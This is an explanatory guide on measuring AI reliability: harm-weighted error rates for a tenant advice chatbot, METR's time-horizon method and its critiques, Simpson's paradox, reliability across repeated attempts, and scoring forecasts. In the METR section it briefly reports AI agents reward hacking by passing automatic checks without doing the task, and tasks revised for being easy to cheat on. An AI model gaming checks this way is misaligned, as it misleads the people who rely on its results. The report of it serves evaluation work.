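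| Task type | Correct | Partial | Wrong (95% interval) | Abstained | Harm weight | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding court rulings | 62 | 10 | 8 (4 to 15) | 20 | 1/3 | 59 |
| Explaining a supplied lease | 90 | 4 | 5 (2 to 11) | 1 | 3 | 75 |
| Stating deposit rules and deadlines | 84 | 5 | 6 (3 to 12) | 5 | 9 | 30 |

The harm weight is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. The net value is the number of correct answers minus the weight times the number of wrong ones. Volunteers look up every ruling, so wrong ones get a weight of only 1/3. Nobody looks up the deadlines, and a client who misses one could lose the whole deposit, so the centre gives those errors a weight of 9. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, a weight of 9 corresponds to answering only when the chatbot is at least 90% likely to be right.

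Court rulings have the highest wrong-answer share but do the least harm. The conditional rate would give yet another order, with rulings at 21%, deadlines at 38% and leases at 50%, although leases have the fewest wrong answers and the highest net value.

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when errors are rare. They show that 100 questions are too few to tell whether volunteers can rely on the chatbot for deadlines. With the number of correct answers held at 84, the net value is 57 if the wrong-answer share is 3%, but −24 if it is 12%. Until the centre has tested more questions, volunteers should also look up deadlines themselves.

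## Tracking how often a system completes tasks

The advice centre may also want its chatbot to do whole jobs, such as reading a lease, working out what the landlord owes and drafting a claim. A draft with no false statements can still leave out half the claim, so the centre also needs to know how many jobs the chatbot finishes. But a plain percentage is hard to interpret, because finishing 80% of five-minute jobs is a much smaller achievement than finishing 80% of day-long ones. METR's time horizon therefore measures each task by how long it takes a person.

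### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR follows four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task while METR times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.
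2. The AI makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores them. Reviewers look for attempts that passed the automatic check without really doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

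If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in minutes, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

The left side is the log-odds of success. A more capable system has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% they are 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β). With α = 4 and β = 0.5, for example, the 50% horizon is 256 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 37 minutes, so someone who needs the system to succeed four times in five should give it tasks of about half an hour rather than four hours.

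METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If the scoring program wrongly failed 2% of correct solutions, even a perfect system would score only about 98%.

The human times come from people who had never seen the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks professionals who already know a project would usually be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

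A long task must also be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next fault, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer, often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The method doesn't suit every kind of work. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little connection between how long questions about videos take people and whether AI succeeds at them.

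### Longer tasks for stronger systems

METR's first set of tasks, from March 2025, ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work. In January 2026, METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 others, because some tasks were confusing or easy to cheat on, or had errors in their scoring. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong systems more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

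The revision also changed the horizons measured for unchanged snapshots. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times the older model's on the old tasks (four doublings) and 59 times on the new ones (almost six). Both ratios have wide margins of error, and a ratio that took one horizon from each set of tasks would mean little.

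METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Timing more people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Stronger models soon outgrew the enlarged set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The chart also had no results then for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, because METR doesn't test every model. A gap may therefore mean only that METR didn't have time to test a model.

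The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. It added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Models did much worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work is hard to check automatically, and it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

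These results don't give a time horizon for judgement, and the time a person takes may be a poor measure of how hard a judgement is for a model. A philosopher might need ten minutes to score an argument that no current model scores well. The advice centre should therefore record work such as filling in a form separately from work such as deciding whether a client has a case worth pursuing.

### Two checks of METR's figures

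In METR's formula, every doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 systems with a curve that could bend. The curve was close to METR's straight line except for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, where difficulty hardly rose with length. They then fitted both the curve and the line to four fifths of the task families and used them to predict results on the remaining fifth. The curve was more accurate on all twelve of their measures.

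This correction mostly affects estimates for earlier systems. It mattered most for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original margins of error. The curves for the strongest systems were almost the same.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart is therefore a good guide to which systems are more capable and roughly by how much, even where the minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten again on longer tasks, in which case a small improvement in ability could make the horizon jump from one day to one week.

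The human times are another source of error. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. But people who give up after six hours would probably have needed longer than those who finished in four, so leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler, whose November 2026 check found doubling times much more reliable than horizons, took failures into account, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

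ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. METR measures the newest systems mainly on hard tasks, so their horizons would then be too low, and progress would be faster than the chart shows.

A horizon is therefore more useful for comparison than for describing a single system. "Its horizon doubled in four months" is a safer statement than "it can do five-hour tasks", as long as both horizons were measured on the same set of tasks.

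### Real tasks at OpenAI

METR chooses its tasks in advance and gives every system the same ones. A company can instead record the work its staff hand to AI each day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often coding agents finished research tasks that OpenAI staff had delegated to them. Without help, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

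Success rates for different kinds of work can be far from the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An OpenAI researcher who mostly delegates monitoring will therefore have a very different opinion of these agents from a colleague who mostly delegates inference programming.

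OpenAI warns that its staff may now delegate differently than in March, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Staff who have learned which tasks agents fail at may stop delegating them, which raises the success rate even if the agents haven't improved. Staff who trust the agents more may give them harder work, which lowers it. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours removes differences in length, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

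OpenAI had made a stronger claim in September, when *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with agents finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks two months later, because the September claim is about the most the system can do on suitable tasks, and the November figure covers whatever tasks staff give it.

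### Is real work far behind the benchmarks?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this kind of data contradicts the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, were 111 and 114 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than these projections implied.

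Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear pass or fail, while real work is messy. METR says much the same about its own tasks, so there is little dispute about the gap's direction, but its size is much less certain.

For the best systems of 1 September, Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's internal horizon would then be about 12 minutes. But METR's measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a twelfth of its 50% horizon. If the same is true of the newer models, 27 hours at 50% means a little over 2 hours at 80%, about 11 times OpenAI's figure. The conversion would then account for most of the factor of 133, though a large gap would remain.

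The 46% success rate gives a similar answer. A typical task in that group takes a person nearly three hours, so agents would probably succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 13 times that.

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the best measure for this purpose, and the calculation above gives that objection some support. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This is hard to check because Naam had little data from Anthropic, and Naam criticises the company for publishing so little. But the ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's internal data with estimates for matching models, so a lead by Anthropic wouldn't explain them.

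The last objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of delegated tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85). In log-odds, going from 80% to 94% is as big a step as going from 50% to 80%. If a step of that size shortens the horizon by a factor of 12, as it did for Opus 4.6, impossible tasks alone could explain the remaining gap at 80%. They would explain much less of the gap at 50%, where an agent would need to succeed on only 59% of the possible tasks.

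The two kinds of data may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long a task would take a colleague who knows the project, a task that counts as one hour at OpenAI might count as three at METR.

The evidence that real progress is slow is weaker than the evidence for a gap. If success rates fall with task length at OpenAI about as steeply as they did for Opus 4.6 in METR's tests, the rise from 23% to 46% since March corresponds to about 2.6 doublings of the horizon, or about one every three months, which is no slower than METR's trend. Naam could still be right that the 80% horizon is growing slowly, because a steady share of impossible tasks, or of careless mistakes on short ones, would hold back the 80% horizon more than the 50% one. A change in what staff delegate could also have affected either figure.

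People outside these companies should not read a benchmark horizon as a forecast for their own work. The centre should not expect a chatbot with a 27-hour horizon to complete half of the centre's 27-hour cases, or even half of its two-hour ones, before testing the chatbot on some of them.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose the centre records every job it gives the chatbot. In the first half of the year, volunteers mostly give it short jobs, such as letters asking for a receipt. As they come to trust it, they give it more long jobs, such as complete claims.

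| | Short jobs finished | Long jobs finished | All jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |
| Second half | 38 of 40 (95%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

The chatbot got better at both short and long jobs, but its overall success rate fell by 11 percentage points because the share of long jobs, which are harder, tripled. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

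Using the same weights for both periods fixes this problem. If short jobs always count for 80% of the result and long jobs for 20%, the first half scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76% and the second scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 85%, a rise of 9 points instead of a fall of 11.

| Fixed weights (short/long) | First half | Second half | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| 50/50 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
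| 40/60 | 48% | 65% | 17 points |

If the chatbot gets better at every kind of job, its overall score will rise with any fixed weights, but the size of the rise depends on the weights. Before looking at the results, the centre should choose weights that match the work it wants the chatbot to do. If the chatbot gets better at one kind of job and worse at another, even the direction of the change depends on the weights, so it's better to report each kind separately as well.

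Fixed weights can make a result less precise. With weights of 40/60, the first half's score depends mostly on just 20 long jobs. The standard error of the 17-point gain is about 7 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 3 to 31 points.

A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the overall success rate when the system hasn't improved. If volunteers had learned in the first half that the chatbot usually fails at long jobs, they might have given it 95 short jobs and 5 long ones in the second half. With the same success rates of 90% and 20%, the overall rate would have risen from 76% to 86.5%. OpenAI's results vary enough between kinds of work for this to matter. If a team gave agents only training checks and complex inference programming, and the agents succeeded at OpenAI's rates, raising the share of checks from 20% to 80% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 68%.

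Two kinds of job may be too few. If volunteers started giving the chatbot harder long jobs, the 45% would understate its improvement on the earlier ones. Dividing the jobs more finely helps until the groups become too small to measure. The centre could avoid the problem altogether by repeating a few standard jobs unchanged in every round, although the results would be less informative about new kinds of work.

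METR uses weights for a related reason. Its tasks come in families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks, so one large family can't dominate the result.

The same caution applies to other uses of METR's method. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimates time horizons from a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. It finds the method useful for ranking models, but warns that the horizons depend on whose solving times it uses, the kind of problem and the mix of attempts available for each model.

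### Success every time

Some jobs are worthless unless every part is right. Suppose the chatbot fills in a claim form with ten boxes and gets each box right 97% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole form right about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). To get the whole form right 95% of the time, it would need to get each box right about 99.5% of the time.

A small gain near the top of the scale can therefore matter a lot. Raising accuracy from 97% to 99.5% per box cuts the share of faulty forms from about one in four to one in twenty.

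The multiplication works only if mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the chatbot makes ten attempts at each of 100 forms and succeeds on 97% of attempts. If its failures are spread randomly across the forms, it gets about 74 forms right all ten times. If it always fails the same three forms, it gets the other 97 right all ten times.

METR's data are closer to the second pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring a system to succeed on four attempts out of four made its 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. If the attempts were independent, a system with Opus 4.6's curve would need an 84% success rate on each attempt to have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four, and its horizon would be about 20 times shorter. The smaller drop fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a system's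 repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail.

Multiplying can also be too optimistic, because a step may become harder when it is part of a longer job. Zhao tested two open reasoning models on chains of steps that a program could check one by one. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same first steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the request. A chatbot that gets 97% of boxes right when asked about them one at a time might get fewer right when given the whole form at once, so the centre should test whole forms.

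### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November, tested this kind of reliability in 18 models with 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

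The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues report three scores:

| Score | What it requires | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | One correct answer | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four | The model can answer the family's questions at least sometimes | 100% |
| Four successes in four | Consistent answers across repeated attempts and related versions | 80.5% to 92.4% |

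*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest every-time score, 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. When one success was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%, so that score hardly separates them any more, though the every-time score still does. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

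The top models' mistakes seem to be scattered across the test. If its answers were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would get four out of four right 85% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy would do so 92% of the time. The measured scores are close to that range. If the mistakes had come from a few families that the models always failed, the top five could not have reached 100% on the easier score. On METR's tasks, by contrast, systems tend to be consistently right or consistently wrong. Retrying or comparing several answers should therefore help more on easy questions like these than on tasks beyond a system's ability.

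About 73% of the wrong answers were to questions that required seeing an image correctly, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these than on text. A chatbot is probably more reliable for text alone than the overall score suggests, but people who photograph documents have good reason to check what it has read.

The best model failed roughly one in thirteen families of easy questions, where a single wrong answer fails the whole family. Rojas concludes that it fails one in thirteen easy questions, which overstates the problem a little, because the top models were wrong on only 2 to 4% of single attempts. With 136 families, the margin of error on a score of 92.4% is about 4 or 5 points, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

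Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, and didn't draw them at random from real use, so the test can't show how often a chatbot fails on the easy questions people usually ask. But the result shows that a very capable system can still make occasional mistakes on simple work, so the centre should include some routine jobs in its test and repeat them.

### What to log for each task

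A volunteer can record most of what the centre needs in a minute or two per job.

| What to log | How to record it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Kind of job, and how long a volunteer would need without AI, estimated before the chatbot tries | Lets the centre compare like with like when the mix changes |
| Help given | None, a hint, a correction, or a volunteer finished it | A job the chatbot finishes alone is different from one it finishes after three corrections |
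| Cost | Fees, and the volunteer's time for writing the request and checking the result | A success can cost more than it saves |
| Judge | Who decided that the job was finished, and by what rule | A lenient judge can look like a better chatbot |

The centre has to estimate a job's difficulty before the chatbot tries it, because a job tends to look easy once the chatbot has done it. It also helps to time volunteers on a few jobs and compare their times with the estimates. If people usually take twice as long as estimated, the centre can adjust its estimates to match.

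The record should count jobs where the volunteer gave up on the chatbot halfway as failures. It should also note jobs that volunteers chose not to give the chatbot. Withheld jobs were one reason METR's second trial with programmers was hard to interpret.

The judge should preferably not know which version of the chatbot did the work. A second volunteer can independently judge a sample of the jobs. If the two disagree on 10 jobs out of 50, the centre shouldn't give much weight to a five-point change in the success rate.

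Costs can grow quickly when agents work for hours. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents. For the centre, volunteers' time is likely to matter more than these charges. Suppose a volunteer takes 30 minutes to write a letter by hand, and using the chatbot takes 6 minutes of writing and checking. If the chatbot succeeds 60% of the time and the volunteer writes the remaining letters by hand, each letter takes an average of 6 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 minutes, which saves 12 minutes. The chatbot saves time if it succeeds on more than 6/30, or 20%, of letters. For a reply that takes 5 minutes by hand, spending 6 minutes using the chatbot would lose time even if it never failed.

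## Estimating present ability from dated results

A test result describes one system on one day, but most decisions depend on what systems can do now or will be able to do in a few months. Analysts can estimate this from older results with simple arithmetic, as long as they keep track of how uncertain each step is.

### The procedure

1. State the claim precisely, with the system, date, configuration, kind of task and measure. "The longest 50% time horizon of any public model on METR's software tasks in November 2026" can turn out right or wrong. "AI can do a day's work" can't.
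2. Take the latest comparable result, with its margin of error. A result from the same kind of test is usually worth more than a slightly newer one from a different kind.
3. Carry the result forward to the date in the claim at a slow and a fast growth rate, using the age formula. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, so for work that is hard to check, the slow rate should be lower and may even be zero.
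4. Allow for differences between the test and the claim. An error that could go either way widens the range, while a known bias shifts it.
5. Write down what would change the estimate, and when it expires.
6. Score it once the answer is known.

People often skip the first step, which is to define the ability they are estimating. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. It defines "powerful AI" precisely enough for the prediction to be proved wrong before putting the chance that it comes true at about 6%.

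### A forecast from January, corrected in March

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a good test of this procedure. On 14 January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but recent growth looked faster.

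On 5 March, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative, citing both METR's estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and the model's results on long tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still struggle half the time with 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours if METR could measure it.

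These figures and METR's November result come from three different sets of tasks.

| Figure | Date | Tasks behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 24 hours (15 to 40) | 14 January 2026 | The trend on METR's original set, where Opus 4.5 led with 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66) | Early March 2026 | The enlarged set of January 2026 |
| Guess of over 100 hours | 5 March 2026 | Tasks like those in the enlarged set |
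| Up to 27 hours | 20 November 2026 | A newer set with much longer tasks |

The 12-hour figure was also fragile. METR first measured about 14.5 hours. According to its results page, it corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March, which probably explains the drop. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

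### Carrying 12 hours forward

If it doubles every seven months, a 12-hour horizon grows to 12 × 2^(9/7), or about 29 hours, over the nine months to November. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows to 12 × 2^(9/3.6), or about 68 hours.

The slow rate is the long-run average from METR (2026), which had to use the original tasks for models older than GPT-4. The fast rate involves some hindsight, because METR didn't publish it until November. In March, a forecaster could have used METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which gives about 51 hours, or 89 days for models since 2024, which gives about 101 hours. Cotra's guess of over 100 hours is close to the higher estimate.

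The range also has to include the margin of error in the Opus 4.6 measurement. Combining the lowest measurement with slow growth and the highest with fast growth gives 13 to 373 hours, but the two errors are unlikely to both be extreme. A common way to approximate the combined error is to express each error as a factor, take the logarithm of each, and then take the square root of the sum of their squares.

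The geometric midpoint of 29 and 68 hours is about 45 hours, and each end is a factor of 1.5 away. The lower limit for Opus 4.6 is a factor of 2.3 below the estimate. Combining the two factors gives √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2.3)²), or about 0.93, which is a factor of 2.5. The lower end of the range is then 45/2.5, or 18 hours.

| Source of uncertainty | Factor below | Factor above | Range after including it |
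|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 1.5 | 1.5 | 29 to 68 hours |
| Margin of error for Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 18 to 260 hours |
| Change of tasks | 2.3 | 2.3 | 13 to 310 hours |

The factor for the change of tasks is a judgement, based on ErnestScribbler's figure for how far a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates, so this allowance seems reasonable.

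A range of 13 to 310 hours is too wide for many purposes, but it reflects how imprecise the March measurement was. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance of a horizon below 24 hours in November was about one in six. On these assumptions, Cotra was right that the forecast was probably too low, but a result near 24 hours was still quite possible.

### Checking against the November result

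The 27-hour horizon METR reported is close to the January median and well inside the forecast range of 15 to 40 hours. The comparison is still valid despite the change of tasks, because the forecast was about what METR would report, and Cotra expected METR to need new tasks. But METR could still report a longer horizon before 31 December. The forecast might also have been accurate partly by luck, if the effects of faster progress and harder tasks cancelled out.

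The March correction looks worse, but may not be. A 50% horizon of 27 hours means that the best public models still fail almost half of 24-hour tasks, which Cotra had found hard to believe. But Cotra was thinking of tasks like those in the enlarged set, and the same models might have had a much longer horizon on those.

To settle this, we would need to know how Opus 4.6 does on the November tasks. If its horizon on them were still 12 hours, the best horizon would have grown only 2.25-fold in nine months, a doubling time of 7.7 months. If the best horizon had instead doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's latest trend suggests, Opus 4.6's horizon on the new tasks would be about 4.8 hours. That would mean either that the new tasks are harder for their length or that the original 12-hour estimate was too high.

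The slow projection of 29 hours came closest to the result of 27, but this is weak evidence that its growth rate was right, because the starting point and the result come from different tasks.

The source of the result matters too. Faisal says the November result involved tasks that take people about a working week. A reader who took this to mean 40 hours would place the result at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast instead of just above the median.

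### From a test to real work

Agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, so estimates of how well they do it have to be lower and less certain. Starting from results on real work is usually better than guessing how much to subtract from a benchmark score.

For one kind of work, OpenAI's internal data let us calculate how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, instead of borrowing the slope from METR's tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures for tasks of four to eight hours as well as for those of two to four hours. Agents finished an estimated 35% of the longer tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. From the two groups, we get a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months.

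That is slower than the three months implied by the borrowed slope, though both calculations are rough. The March horizon is especially uncertain because agents scored far below 50% on both groups of tasks. Projecting 2.2 hours forward two months at the same slow and fast rates as before gives about 2.7 to 3.3 hours for December. Even with a generous margin added, this is a much better starting point than METR's 27 hours for a company with similar work.

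A time horizon also doesn't measure how much faster a person will work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested this more directly in a pilot study. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had AI, so this figure compares a newer model with an older one. It comes from a single task and could be quite different for other work.

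### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One event can't show this, since a 70% forecast allows for either outcome. Forecasters therefore need to record many predictions, with dates and probabilities, before they know the answers.

The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all predictions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

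Cotra's forecast can be split into three predictions about the longest horizon METR would report in 2026.

| Prediction | Date | Probability | Result so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 hours | 14 January 2026 | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| More than 24 hours | 14 January 2026 | 50% | Yes | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| More than 40 hours | 14 January 2026 | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

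The average is 0.11, but all three forecasts depend on the same METR result, so they provide little more evidence than one would. If METR had reported 41 hours, the average would have been 0.31. The March guess of over 100 hours can't be scored this way because it had no probability attached and depended on a measurement that METR might not be able to make.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of

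*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second part doesn't depend on the forecaster, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones also score better. If half of all events happen, someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. Someone who answers 90% or 10%, and is right nine times out of ten, scores 0.09.

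It takes many forecasts to recognise a badly calibrated forecaster. Cotra's range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the result 60% of the time. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, there is about a 5% chance that three or fewer out of ten such ranges will contain the result.

The predictions that resolve first may also be unusual. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this point about ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems forecast real events. Only a fraction of its questions have resolved, and most of those are short-term. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the same problem affects anyone who scores a forecasting record early.

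### How forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters have guessed both too high and too low, sometimes in the same set of predictions. In December 2024, Cotra forecast AI results for the end of 2025 and was too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% about a week after the forecast. Cotra also expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. A starting figure that was too low may explain part of that error.

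Others also expected faster progress in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for a jump in ability that might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. METR's estimate for the best model passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than those arguments suggested was possible. An error of that size matters much more when planning for 2025 than when planning for the rest of the decade.

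Forecasters have also been surprised by how fast AI was improving. In their November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, called the speed-up that METR had found at Anthropic "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AIs would surpass the best human teams at research before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027. Nobody can check the new forecast yet, and it relies on METR's estimate of the speed-up, which has a wide margin of error.

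People can't reliably judge which way a forecast missed from how surprised they feel. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's review of its predictions for 2025 had experienced much more progress than expected, and so was puzzled that the project's forecast of how much AI would speed up work had scored so badly.

Expertise doesn't guarantee better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the overall result doesn't show which group understood AI better.

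People can still disagree about a prediction after it has been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years. In July 2026, the institute claimed that AI had caught up. If so, even Cowen's estimate was slightly too long.

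Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes how much ForecastBench's results on prediction-market questions show, because the forecasters receive the market's current price and a system could score well by largely copying it. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number tested. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems in its own tournament to prevent copying.

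These records don't support correcting every AI forecast in the same direction. A forecaster can look for a pattern in their own past errors, but until they have enough errors to find one, a wide range is safer than a standard correction.

### Matching the estimate to the decision

A risk assessor at a government agency may care most about the upper end of the range, which is what the most capable systems might manage, even if it's unlikely. Multiplying 27 hours by 2.3 to allow for error in the human times gives 62 hours. If companies had unreleased systems three months ahead of public ones, growth at the fast rate would multiply that by another 1.8, giving about 110 hours.

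AI's horizon on some tasks may be much longer than a general estimate suggests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on difficult software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. Instead of relying on a general horizon, the assessor should ask how easily an AI system could check its own progress on a dangerous task.

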